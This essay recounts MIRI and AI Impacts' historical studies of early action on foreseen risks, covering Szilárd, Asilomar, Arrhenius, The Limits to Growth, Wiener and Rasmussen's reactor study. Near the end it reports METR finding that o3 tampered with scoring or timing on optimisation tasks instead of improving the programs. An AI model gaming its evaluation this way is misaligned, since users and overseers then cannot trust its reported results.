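# Case studies by MIRI and AI Impacts of early action on foreseen technological risks (2013–2016)

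## The question MIRI and AI Impacts asked of history

Between 2013 and 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, two groups that study the future of artificial intelligence, searched history for people who had foreseen a technological danger and acted on it well ahead of time. They wanted to know whether such efforts had ever done any good. They looked briefly at about a dozen cases and wrote long reports on two. One report concerns the physicist Leó Szilárd. In 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, he patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron causes a nuclear event that releases more than one neutron, so that the events multiply. He later tried to keep the science behind such a bomb from reaching Germany. The other report concerns the Asilomar conference of February 1975 in California, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for research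 on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. People sometimes cite both episodes as examples of successful foresight. MIRI wanted to check whether the stories were true and whether they held any lesson for AI.

MIRI, in Berkeley, California, does research that it hopes will improve humanity's odds of handling AI-related events at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director in 2013, started the inquiry. Jonah Sinick did the first round of research. He had already published a similar email exchange with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about insecticide-treated nets. Katja Grace wrote the two long reports as a research assistant at MIRI. Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, introduces her as a researcher at AI Impacts who has surveyed AI researchers about when they expect superhuman AI and collected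 data on how fast AI tends to progress.

### The objection

The work began when Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, asked how anyone should act on the conclusion that AIs might not be friendly to humans, given how little anyone knows about AI. Muehlhauser wanted to answer the strongest version of this objection that he and Sinick could build. When they talked to Aaronson, however, they found that his objection rested on a belief about when AI would arrive. According to Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Aaronson thought AI was probably several centuries away. He told them that if he had given significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks "would almost certainly be different". Muehlhauser had already argued about timing in an earlier article, *When Will AI Be Created?*, and considered the point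 answered.

On 15 June 2013 Muehlhauser wrote to Sinick and proposed to develop an objection that Aaronson had not quite made: even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, "how on earth can we know what to do about it ..."? Unlike Aaronson's doubt, this objection still applies for someone who expects AI in, say, 2070, because a person can be quite sure that something is coming and still have no idea what to do about it fifty years ahead. Some of the people MIRI hoped to persuade held this view. In *"Can we know what to do about AI?": An Introduction*, Sinick (2013) invited readers of the discussion forum LessWrong to suggest historical cases, and one replied that this "fog of the future" objection was what kept them from taking MIRI more seriously.

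The objection rests on a claim Muehlhauser called P, that highly targeted action today can hardly ever influence a specific distant event for the better. He wrote that such action might have no lasting effect, miss its target completely, or backfire. Backfiring is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to act early, because if an action is about as likely to do harm as good, its expected benefit is roughly zero, and putting more money or talent into it does not help.

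Muehlhauser distinguished targeted from broad interventions to explain what someone worried about AI should do instead if P is true. A targeted intervention helps only if the foreseen problem is real. His example was the mathematical research on "Friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. A broad intervention helps with many problems, including ones nobody has foreseen. His examples were improving the institutions that make decisions and spreading rationality. Targeted work succeeds only if the danger exists, takes roughly the expected form, and arrives while the work done now is still applicable. Broad work needs only the safe assumption that there will be crises of some kind and that wiser people will handle them better. P amounts to the claim that targeted work almost always fails.

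P is therefore an argument against the particular kind of work MIRI was doing, not for ignoring AI. It also does not quite support the conclusion Muehlhauser cautiously drew from it, that it "might" weigh in favour of broad work. Showing that targeted action fails does not show that broad work would do better, since better institutions might be unachievable or might make little difference to AI. The distinction between targeted and broad work is also unclear. In the discussion under Sinick's post, one participant offered lobbying for government regulation of AI research as something less targeted than Friendly AI mathematics, though it is plainly still about AI.

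MIRI had a stake in the answer because it was investigating whether its own programme made sense. As a safeguard, it committed in advance to publishing the whole correspondence, with minor editing, whatever Sinick found. This did not remove MIRI's stake, but it lets outsiders see which cases the two men considered and why they dropped some of them.

Muehlhauser was open to abstract arguments for P but cared more about historical evidence. He wanted to know what seemingly similar cases could teach, whether they were similar in the ways that mattered, and what would have happened if nobody had acted. The last question is about an action's counterfactual effect, or the difference it made. Historians cannot observe what would have happened without the action, and Muehlhauser referred Sinick to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's writing on how hard that is to reconstruct.

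### The studies, 2013 to 2017

Sinick's two-month investigation took the form of emails, the last sent on 14 August 2013. He also posted notes on several cases to LessWrong as he went. MIRI published the full exchange with a summary on 4 September. Most of the investigations were shallow, and several took up a single message. On Asilomar, Sinick read the Wikipedia article and its references, and told Muehlhauser he had nothing substantive to say. MIRI said it had covered too few cases to draw confident conclusions yet, and was publishing early to find out whether readers thought the project worth continuing.

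The project continued more slowly and with a narrower scope. In April 2014 Grace interviewed a historian of nuclear secrecy for MIRI's investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). MIRI released Grace's 67-page report on Asilomar on 30 June 2015 and the 72-page report on Szilárd on 7 October 2015. Both draw on published histories, primary documents and new interviews. For Asilomar, Grace spoke to two of the conference's organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, to the Harvard geneticist George Church, and to Alexander Berger of GiveWell. MIRI warned in both announcements, *New report* (2015) on Asilomar and *New report* (2015) on Szilárd, that nobody had separately vetted the basic conclusions. The reports therefore deserve about the weight of careful work by one researcher. The choice of subjects is a little surprising, since Sinick had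 set Szilárd's patent aside as a poor example and had barely looked into Asilomar.

The last piece, AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), is much shorter. AI Impacts published it as a web page on 16 August 2016 and last updated it on 8 October 2017. It is part of the same project as Grace's reports and has four entries. For each entry, it considers how closely the effort resembles present work on AI risk, and leaves aside for now whether the effort succeeded.

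### The six characteristics

P covers two features of AI safety work: it aims at one specific problem, and it starts long before that problem arrives. By 2015 Grace was using a list of six features, which came out of a conversation with Berger and Paul Christiano about what made preparations for AI look unpromising to Berger. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) lists the six as follows, though not all of the examples here are Grace's.

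- Novelty. The predicted event is relatively unlike problems that people have met before. A new disease is only partly novel, because gloves, quarantine and hospitals work against it much as they do against old diseases. Government by non-humans would be novel through and through.
- Low scientific concern. Highly credentialed and credible scientists are not very worried. For about five years after Szilárd filed his patent, most other physicists took little interest in the danger he had in mind.
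- Complex prediction. The forecast takes more complicated reasoning than, for instance, the basic physics of climate change. That more carbon dioxide will warm the planet is a fairly simple prediction by this standard. Whether an altered gut bacterium could start an epidemic is a harder matter, which calls for virology, bacteriology and epidemiology together.
- Specific solution. The response is of little use unless the predicted problem turns up. A technique for containing a dangerous AI has no value in a world without dangerous AIs, whereas basic research in decision theory, the study of rational choice, would keep some.
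- Low feedback. The response is a single attempt, with few chances to see how it is going and adjust. Grace illustrates the opposite with the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If scientists are confident that carbon dioxide largely determines the chance of the current stopping, they can judge their progress by measuring the gas, even if the current never slows.
- Early action. Work begins fifteen years or more before the date at which people expect the danger. Someone who began in 1934 to guard against a weapon they expected in 1950 would qualify, even though the weapon in fact arrived in 1945.

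The fifteen-year threshold is a convention. Sinick's post had asked for predictions ten or more years out, and MIRI was interested in events at least a few decades away. The definition also depends on how far off the forecaster expected the danger to be, and people who worry about a distant danger do not always write down a date. AI Impacts could say only that Szilárd quite plausibly expected nuclear weapons to be fifteen years off.

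The list gives one thoughtful sceptic's six grounds for doubt, and Grace says only that they "arguably" mark out AI safety work as particularly unlikely to succeed. Nobody had first shown that past efforts with these features failed more often than others. Novelty, complexity and a lack of concern among scientists are mainly reasons to suspect that the forecast is wrong. If it is wrong, effort spent on a specific solution is wasted. Low feedback and an early start would cause trouble even if the forecast were correct, because people would work for years without knowing whether they were helping.

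The list supports roughly this argument. AI safety efforts have these six characteristics, and very few successful efforts have had them, so AI safety efforts will probably not succeed. AI Impacts points out that the second premise could be true for two reasons. People may have often made efforts of this kind and nearly always failed, or they may have hardly ever tried. Only the first explanation would justify pessimism. Suppose, for illustration, that history contains three successes with all six characteristics. The record is encouraging if they came out of four attempts, but MIRI had good reason to worry if they came out of three hundred.

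The inquiry therefore needed a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their success rate is evidence about it. The set had to include failures as well as successes, because a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone.

### What counts as success

After finding the right cases, a researcher still has to judge which of them succeeded, and Grace's report on Asilomar distinguishes more than one sense of success. To see the difference, suppose an engineer warns a riverside town that it may well flood within twenty years. The town builds an embankment, and the river never rises in those twenty years.

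If the engineer said that a flood would come, the prediction was wrong, but it may well have been reasonable at the time. If the rainfall records implied a one-in-five chance of a ruinous flood, the engineer was right to speak up, and twenty years without a flood do not show otherwise. Grace makes the same allowance for the scientists of 1975, who did not necessarily think the danger more likely than not. Even quite a low chance of a large enough catastrophe can justify precautions.

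The embankment met its immediate aim, since it stands where the town wanted it. It did not reduce harm, because there was no flood for it to hold back, though it may have had good or bad side effects, which Grace counts separately. Whether it would have reduced harm had the danger been real depends on how high the embankment is and how high the water would have come. An engineer can estimate the answer, but nobody can now observe it. Grace also considers whether a plan was good in expectation, meaning on average across everything that might have happened, with each outcome weighted by how likely it was. By that standard the town may have spent its money well.

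P is a claim about what actions achieve, so the accuracy of a forecast cannot settle it. If a forecaster was right about the danger and the response did nothing, the case supports P. A false alarm is harder to use as evidence, because there was no harm for the action to reduce. It bears on P only through a judgement of what the action would have done against a real danger, and that judgement is the part of the record with the least evidence behind it. Where the danger was real, it is hard to tell what the action changed, because the harm might have been just as small if nobody had acted.

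A forecaster can also be right without having had good reasons. Wellerstein told Grace that, in his view, there was no good reason in 1934 to think Szilárd's idea would work, since it needed a nuclear process that nobody had yet discovered. If he is right, Szilárd's foresight is weaker support for early action than it looks. People deciding today whether to act on a forecast about AI can only judge how good the reasons for it are. If Wellerstein is right, people who judged Szilárd's idea that way in 1934 would have been right to turn him away.

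## Arrhenius's forecast of global warming and The Limits to Growth

In his first email to Sinick, Muehlhauser suggested several forecasts to check, including two about the environment. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in its air doubled. In 1972 four researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a book about what happens when population and industry keep growing on a finite planet. Both cases are better evidence about whether people can foresee distant changes than about whether early action works, because hardly anyone acted on Arrhenius's forecast and MIRI reported nothing about what people did in response to the book.

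### Arrhenius's calculation

A draft of an earlier MIRI article credited Arrhenius with predicting, to within 2°C, how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Muehlhauser and his co-author cut the passage because they had no time to check it, and in 2013 Muehlhauser passed it to Sinick.

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through to the ground but absorbs part of the infrared radiation that the ground gives off. To calculate this effect, Arrhenius needed to know how strongly the gas absorbs radiation from a body about as warm as the Earth, but he could not afford the apparatus to measure it. *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* ("carbonic acid" was the usual name for carbon dioxide) instead uses the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the moon. This radiation passes through more air, and so more carbon dioxide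 and water vapour, when the moon is low than when it is high. By comparing measurements taken at different heights, Arrhenius could estimate how much heat each gas absorbs.

Arrhenius then divided most of the globe into boxes of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude. For each box and season, he calculated the ground temperature that would rebalance incoming and outgoing heat if carbon dioxide levels changed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, so he raised the humidity to match and calculated again. He assumed that clouds, winds and ocean currents would not change. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) cites an estimate that the work took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations.

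For a doubling, his table gives a warming of about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north. He also noticed a pattern in it. Each time the carbon dioxide grows by the same multiple, the temperature rises by nearly the same amount. In modern notation,

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration, C the new one, and S the warming from one doubling. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million therefore warms the planet about as much as going from 560 to 1,120, although the second step takes twice as much gas. The reason is that at the wavelengths where carbon dioxide absorbs best, the air is nearly opaque already. Extra gas does most of its work at the edges of those bands, where it absorbs weakly.

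In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Arrhenius's 5 to 6°C is well above the best estimate, and "within 2°C" is true only when measured from the top of the range. According to Crawford, Arrhenius also gave a figure of 3–4°C in a popular lecture in 1896, which is much closer to the panel's estimate. Both of his figures can only be compared with other estimates, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled.

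Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026) gives the world average carbon dioxide concentration for 2025 as 426.8 parts per million, or 1.53 times the level of 1750. The base-2 logarithm of 1.53 is 0.61, so this rise should cause about 61 per cent of the warming from a full doubling. If S is 5.5°C, roughly the middle of Arrhenius's table, that is 3.4°C of warming. If S is 3°C, it is 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.5°C. Measured warming may still differ from all of these figures, because the formula gives the warming once the oceans have finished warming in response, and it leaves out other gases and the cooling effect of smog. Still, 3.4°C looks too high, since AIP's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, says warming was approaching 1.5°C around 2024.

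### Is it the same equation?

Sinick told Muehlhauser that Arrhenius's equation relating temperature to carbon dioxide "is the same equation used today", and MIRI repeated this in its summary. The claim is about half right, because Arrhenius did not derive such a formula. He had an equation for the balance of heat and a table of results, and he offered the logarithmic pattern as a convenience that held only over the range he had investigated. His figures depart from it slightly. For example, in the band just north of the equator, a logarithmic formula set to match his result for a doubling of carbon dioxide does not exactly match his other values.

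| Carbon dioxide, as a multiple of the 1896 level | Arrhenius's figure | Exact logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −3.0°C | −2.9°C |
| 1.5 | 3.2°C | 2.9°C |
| 2 | 5.0°C | 5.0°C |
| 2.5 | 6.4°C | 6.5°C |
| 3 | 7.3°C | 7.8°C |

Climate scientists still use a logarithm, but usually to calculate the extra heat that added carbon dioxide traps, rather than the warming itself. A standard approximation puts this heat, in watts per square metre, at 5.35 times the natural logarithm of C / C₀, or about 3.7 for a doubling. The resulting surface warming is much harder to calculate because it depends on clouds and other things that Arrhenius held fixed. He was right that warming follows the logarithm of the concentration, but his coefficient was too high.

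Katz (2016), in *Pictures of climate change*, puts Arrhenius within a factor of two or three of modern estimates and wonders whether he guessed well or whether the effect is so robust that even crude methods find it. There is reason to suspect some luck. Langley, whose readings Arrhenius used, had warned that he was not absolutely sure of any conclusion from his investigation. The readings were so irregular that Arrhenius had to group and adjust them. In a few places they implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it, which is impossible, so he set those values to zero. The data went up to only 1.5 times the existing carbon dioxide level. Arrhenius acknowledged that his figures above that level, including the famous one for a doubling, were extrapolated and probably too high.

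### Ångström's objection

In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström published an apparent refutation. His assistant, Herr Koch, had passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and found that removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation got through. Ångström concluded that a trace of the gas already blocks nearly all the radiation it can block, so adding more would have almost no effect. Water vapour also seemed to absorb at the same wavelengths, which would further reduce carbon dioxide's effect.

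Koch's measurement was slightly off: he reported that absorption had fallen by no more than 0.4 per cent, while a modern calculation cited by AIP puts the drop at about 1 per cent. The bigger problem was Ångström's reasoning. He treated the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube, but the planet loses its heat to space from the thin upper layers. When those layers hold more carbon dioxide, the heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The surface then has to warm until the balance returns, even if the air near the ground is completely opaque.

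Arrhenius made much of this argument in a long reply the following year, but other scientists seem to have missed or misunderstood it. In 1951 the American Meteorological Society's standard compendium still described the carbon dioxide theory as abandoned because of the objection about water vapour. Hardly anything of value was learned about global warming for more than half a century after 1896, according to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997).

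Sinick settled the dispute by heavily discounting Ångström because Arrhenius appeared to be the much more accomplished scientist. He called this a surface impression. It happens to favour the man who was right, but it would have been a poor guide in 1900. Arrhenius had made his name with a theory of how salts dissolve, while Ångström was an expert on measuring the solar spectrum, so he was closer to being a specialist. A careful outsider at the time could reasonably have thought the forecast possible but unproven. That is less credit than the cut passage gave Arrhenius, but much more than most of his contemporaries did.

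### Coal, and whether warming would be welcome

The forecast depended not only on physics but also on how fast people would burn fuel, which Arrhenius badly underestimated. He reckoned that the oceans would absorb five sixths of any added carbon dioxide and that, at the 1896 rate of burning, its concentration would take perhaps 3,000 years to double. (Crawford gives 3,000 years without the oceans and 500 with them, but the two figures must be swapped, since absorption can only slow the rise.) By 1908 coal use had grown so much that he spoke of centuries instead, which was still far too long. Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026) puts the latest annual increase at 2.8 parts per million. Even if the increase stayed at that rate, the concentration would reach twice its 1750 level in the early 2070s.

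Arrhenius also expected the warming to benefit people. The magazine Distillations quotes his popular 1908 book, in which he looked forward to "more equable and better climates", especially in cold regions, and to larger harvests. He had done the calculation to explain the ice ages, not to advise anyone, and he mentioned future warming only in passing.

Sinick thought the case counted against the usefulness of predicting the far future. People mostly ignored Arrhenius, and if they had believed him and burned more fuel for humanitarian reasons, they would have done harm. AIP relates that another eminent scientist, Walther Nernst, did fantasise about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate.

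This is a fair illustration of how targeted action can backfire, as we would expect if proposition P is true, but it is hypothetical because nobody lit the coal seams. The harm would have come from one response, chosen in the mistaken belief that warming is good. Somebody who took the forecast seriously could instead have started a careful, continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air. When the engineer Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that the gas was increasing and warming the planet, meteorologists doubted that it was increasing at all, because the old measurements were so unreliable. The question stayed open until Charles Keeling's measurements around 1960. The instruments of 1900 might not have been good enough to begin such a record then, but if they had been, the record would have been useful whether warming turned out to be beneficial or disastrous.

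### What The Limits to Growth said

The Club of Rome, a private association of business people, scientists and officials, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The four built a computer model, World3, that tracks how population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources change and affect one another.

Much of the book's argument depends on how quickly exponential growth uses up a fixed stock. For example, known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use around 1970, but use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year. Reserves that would last s years at constant use run out after ln(rs + 1) / r years if use grows at a rate r, which here is 95 years. Even large discoveries add surprisingly little time while use keeps growing. If prospectors found enough chromium to make the reserves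 five times as large, they would last 154 years.

World3 adds feedback. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As industry uses up resources, what remains is harder to extract, and a rising share of investment has to go into mining and drilling. Eventually too little is left to replace worn-out machinery. Industry shrinks, farming and medicine shrink with it, and population falls. In the book's "standard run", this happens before 2100. When Meadows and her colleagues doubled the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. They could avoid a collapse in the model by holding population and capital steady.

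The main claim of *The Limits to Growth* was that if growth continued as before, collapse would probably come within about a hundred years. The book presented its model runs as patterns of behaviour rather than as dated forecasts. People often misremember it as predicting that the world would end by the year 2000.

### Sinick's reversal

Sinick began without reading the book. On 17 June 2013 he wrote that its more extreme claims had never deserved much weight, because the team had no strong record and seemed to have overlooked that one resource could be substituted for another. Five days later he added that Donella Meadows had been about 31, Dennis Meadows about 30 and Randers about 27, and that neither Randers nor Behrens had finished a doctorate. He judged the project doomed from the start and considered the investigation complete. He also drew a lesson for MIRI, whose staff were also young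 and inexperienced.

Muehlhauser did not accept this and asked whether the forecasts had actually been wrong, and whether the four had overlooked substitution or had reasons for thinking it would not matter. Without answers, he wrote, "we're just left with a priori guesses" about how youth and prestige affect accuracy. Sinick looked at a synopsis of the book's thirty-year update and still thought the evidence was weak and apparently cherry-picked.

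Then he read most of the original, and his view changed considerably. On 7 July, as Muehlhauser and Sinick published it, he wrote that critics and defenders had both misrepresented the book, that it qualified its claims carefully, and that it did not look naive even after forty years. Its fourth chapter discussed substitution at length. He suspected that less careful writers on the same subject had damaged its reputation. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, had said in the late 1960s that an utter breakdown would come within fifteen years.

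Sinick's first method, which drew on the four authors' ages, gave a confident but wrong answer about what the book contained, and the lesson he had drawn for MIRI lost most of its support. The episode is also a reason to doubt other verdicts in the correspondence, because several of them rest on no more reading than he had done in June.

### Substitution, and the scenarios against the data

Economists have long thought that The Limits to Growth, though careful, was mistaken. In the best-known version of their objection, Julian Simon argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises and people respond by using less of it, finding more, or switching to something else. The book's model, World3, has no explicit prices, so it can include this response only through its designers' assumptions about technology. Sinick added that people could have predicted ruinous shortages at many points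 in history and been wrong. Muehlhauser was less sure that history was a useful guide, because economies have depended on continual technological advance only since the Industrial Revolution. He had also heard that resource prices had sometimes moved as Simon expected and sometimes not.

The Limits to Growth countered that unlimited resources would not save a growing economy, because pollution would grow too, and removing each further fraction of it costs far more than the last. This seems right. Mine owners charge more when copper runs short, but for most of the industrial era nobody charged for putting carbon dioxide into the air, so no rising price discouraged emissions. Simon's argument is strong against the book's standard run, in which resources run out, but much weaker against a collapse caused by pollution. That doesn't make such a collapse likely, since governments can limit or tax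 pollution, and sometimes do.

Later researchers have compared the scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used an updated version of World3 and found the closest fit with two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both within a couple of decades of her study, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in a steep collapse. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and again got overshoot and decline, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and later than those projected in 1972.

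None of this yet tests the main claim, because until about 2020 the scenarios run close together and all show growth. Vipul Naik, whom Sinick consulted, pointed out in 2013 that a model can combine modest near-term predictions with bold long-term ones, so early success is little evidence for the rest. Retuning a model to match the record makes it describe the past better, but the match is then no longer a successful prediction. MIRI could fairly say that the book made no significant predictions that had turned out wrong, although the book had made few that anyone could have checked by then.

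Sinick reported that *The Limits to Growth* made no policy recommendations. The book gave no detailed programme, but it did argue against delay. In the model run by Meadows and her colleagues, stabilising policies introduced in 1975 led to a lasting balance, while the same policies introduced in 2000 left the world short of food and resources before 2100. No government adopted the package in 1975, so the case for acting early rests on the model alone. Any smaller effects of the book would be hard to detect. A reader commenting on MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* noted that people sometimes heed a warning and avoid the danger, and gave *The Limits to Growth* as a possible example. If the book did persuade some people to have fewer children or waste less, the world would have moved a little further from the model's standard run, and critics could have cited the difference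 as another failure of the forecast.

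## Norbert Wiener on automation and Norman Rasmussen on reactor accidents

Sinick also looked at warnings about machines from Norbert Wiener and Norman Rasmussen, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the late 1940s he began to warn that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment, and that machines might pursue the purpose people gave them rather than the one people had in mind. Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, led a study in the 1970s of how likely American reactors were to have a serious accident. Sinick judged Wiener a poor forecaster and thought Rasmussen's study had little to do with AI. He did fairly light reading on both, and his view of Wiener does not hold up well.

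### Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment

In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described a fast computer as the central nervous system of a factory. Thermometers and photoelectric cells would supply it with readings, and motors would carry out its instructions. Such computers would replace simple judgement, as earlier machines had replaced muscle. Wiener thought skilled scientists and administrators might keep their jobs, but that once the change was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

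Wiener tried to interest union officials, without success. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he explained that a large manufacturer had asked him for advice on automatic controls and that he had refused. He thought refusing was not enough, because other people would soon have the same ideas. He suggested that the union could help make the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or could try to suppress the technology, and he offered to back either policy. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him also giving his "standard warning" about automatic factories at a dinner for business managers.

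Reuther was more responsive than earlier union leaders, but the joint planning Wiener wanted never happened. The case offers little evidence about proposition P because nobody carried out either policy. If the union had chosen suppression and succeeded, it would probably have done harm by holding down productivity and, with it, wages.

In the letter, Wiener also guessed that a critical situation would arise in "some ten to twenty years", or within two years if a war forced industry to replace workers quickly. He expected it to be far worse than the 1930s. The forecast was wrong. The annual unemployment rate in the United States never reached 7 per cent from 1959 to 1969, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. The first wave of automation put more than a million factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but it did not cause a depression.

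### Whether Wiener misunderstood economics

In a longer post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Sinick (2013) blamed the error on ignorance of economics. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky in which an economy has 30 units of labour. A hot dog takes two units to make and a bun takes one, so people make ten of each. If a machine cuts the labour for a hot dog to one unit, some workers move from hot dogs to buns, and the economy produces fifteen of each with everyone still employed.

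The example works because the displaced workers can do something the machine cannot. This is a reasonable account of the 1960s, when machines took over some tasks but people still did most of them. But Wiener was describing a world in which machines could do nearly anything an average person could. Suppose machines make both the hot dogs and the buns for less than it costs to feed a worker. People could still find work by undercutting the machines, but they could not live on the pay. A reader made roughly this point to Sinick, suggesting the wage might be a penny an hour. Sinick replied that nobody would work for a penny, so the wage would have to be higher. But if nobody accepts the only wage employers will pay, the result is the unemployment Wiener predicted.

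On wages, Wiener told Reuther that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slave labour. His argument about what would happen once such machines existed was sound, or at least respectable, but he was wrong to think they were ten to twenty years away.

Sinick also noted that unemployment had been about 6 per cent when Wiener wrote and about 7 per cent in later decades. A reader answered that the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent. Sinick pointed to other likely causes, such as longer education, longer retirement, and more women taking jobs. These probably explain much of the fall, though nobody in the discussion worked out how much.

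Wiener's forecast looks slightly better now than it did in 2013, though it has not come true. American unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 per cent throughout 2025, and no depression of the kind he described had occurred by late 2026. But machines that do a wide range of mental work have existed for only a few years, so the part of his argument about them has barely been tested.

### The dispute over Sinick's verdict

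In an email of 22 July 2013, Sinick concluded that Wiener's views seemed naive, at least in hindsight, and that Wiener did not seem to have changed them much in response to evidence. He called Wiener a "hedgehog", Tetlock's term for a forecaster who relies on one big idea, and thought the case supported Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs forecast badly. MIRI repeated most of this in its published summary.

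In the discussion under that summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked what evidence Wiener had failed to respond to. Sinick answered that he no longer remembered what he had in mind and might not have had good reasons. His best guess was that he had relied on a strong prior belief that people rarely seek out and understand other views. Dai objected that the project's whole purpose was to gather evidence, so readers would naturally take its conclusions as findings.

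Dai also noticed that Wiener's 1960 article on the consequences of automation does not return to the subject of unemployment, which would be odd if Wiener still thought it urgent. This is weak evidence that Wiener had changed his mind, because the article is mainly about something else, but Sinick had even less evidence that he hadn't.

Sinick replied that the point hardly mattered. He had mainly wanted to show that Wiener's forecast is no reason to think predictions about AI are impossible, which holds whether Wiener had reasoned badly or had not been wrong at all. That is fair, but it does not support the claim about hedgehogs. If Sinick assumed that Wiener, like most people, ignored other views, he could not then use Wiener as evidence that such people forecast badly. Sinick had taken the theory from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* and had still not read Tetlock's own book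 on the subject when the correspondence ended in August.

### The warning about purposes

Wiener's other warning, that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask, has held up much better. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an early version from his 1949 essay "The Machine Age". He made the argument most fully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), published in *Science*.

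Wiener began with game-playing programs, including IBM's checkers programs. Such a program scores a possible move by adding up features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. A program that learns also compares its wins with its losses and adjusts the weight of each feature. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program of this kind could beat the person who had written it. He took this as proof that a machine can arrive at strategies its designer did not foresee.

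Machines also work faster than people, who may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who fall over because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine that has learned strategy from war games may win on points but destroy the country it was meant to defend, if the rules of the game do not reflect what the country wants. Wiener advised people who use such machines to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

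Sinick thought these predictions too vague to assess and found nothing later by Wiener on the subject, though Wiener returned to it in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In the article, Wiener gives no date for the danger and no remedy beyond care and imagination, so it is not an example of early action. But he does predict what will happen if people give a capable machine a goal that only roughly matches what they want, and researchers can now test that prediction.

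In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR gave OpenAI's model o3 tasks such as making a program run faster. In some attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring or the timing instead of improving the program. This is close to what Wiener described, but he expected trouble because people would not fully communicate their purpose. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such tricks, it answered no. A machine can apparently have the right information about the purpose and still pursue the score. AI developers were still reporting this sort of behaviour in 2026.

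### How Rasmussen's team estimated the risk

Rasmussen had to estimate the probability of a core meltdown before one had happened in an American reactor of the usual types. By 1975 those reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years. Until then, regulators had listed the accidents they considered credible and required each plant to withstand them, without calculating how likely each accident was.

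Earlier attempts to calculate the risk of a reactor catastrophe had gone badly. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ a year. Bartel points out in *WASH-1400* (2016), a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the lower probability implies a wait of about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The result was absurd partly because it is hard to allow for a single mistake that disables several safety systems at once.

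The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number, took about 60 people three years. They used two kinds of diagram.

An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. Each path ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. An analyst calculates how often a path occurs by multiplying the frequency of the initial failure by the probability of each branch along it.

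A fault tree supplies the probabilities for those branches. It works backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose emergency cooling fails if a shared valve sticks, or if both of two pumps break down. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 demands and each pump fails once in 100, the chance that cooling fails is roughly

1/1,000 + (1/100 × 1/100) = 0.0011

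If, for illustration, pipes burst once in 1,000 reactor-years and cooling then fails in about one case in 900, the two failures should occur together about once in 900,000 reactor-years. The method is useful because there are records of how often valves, pumps and operators fail, even if the whole system never has.

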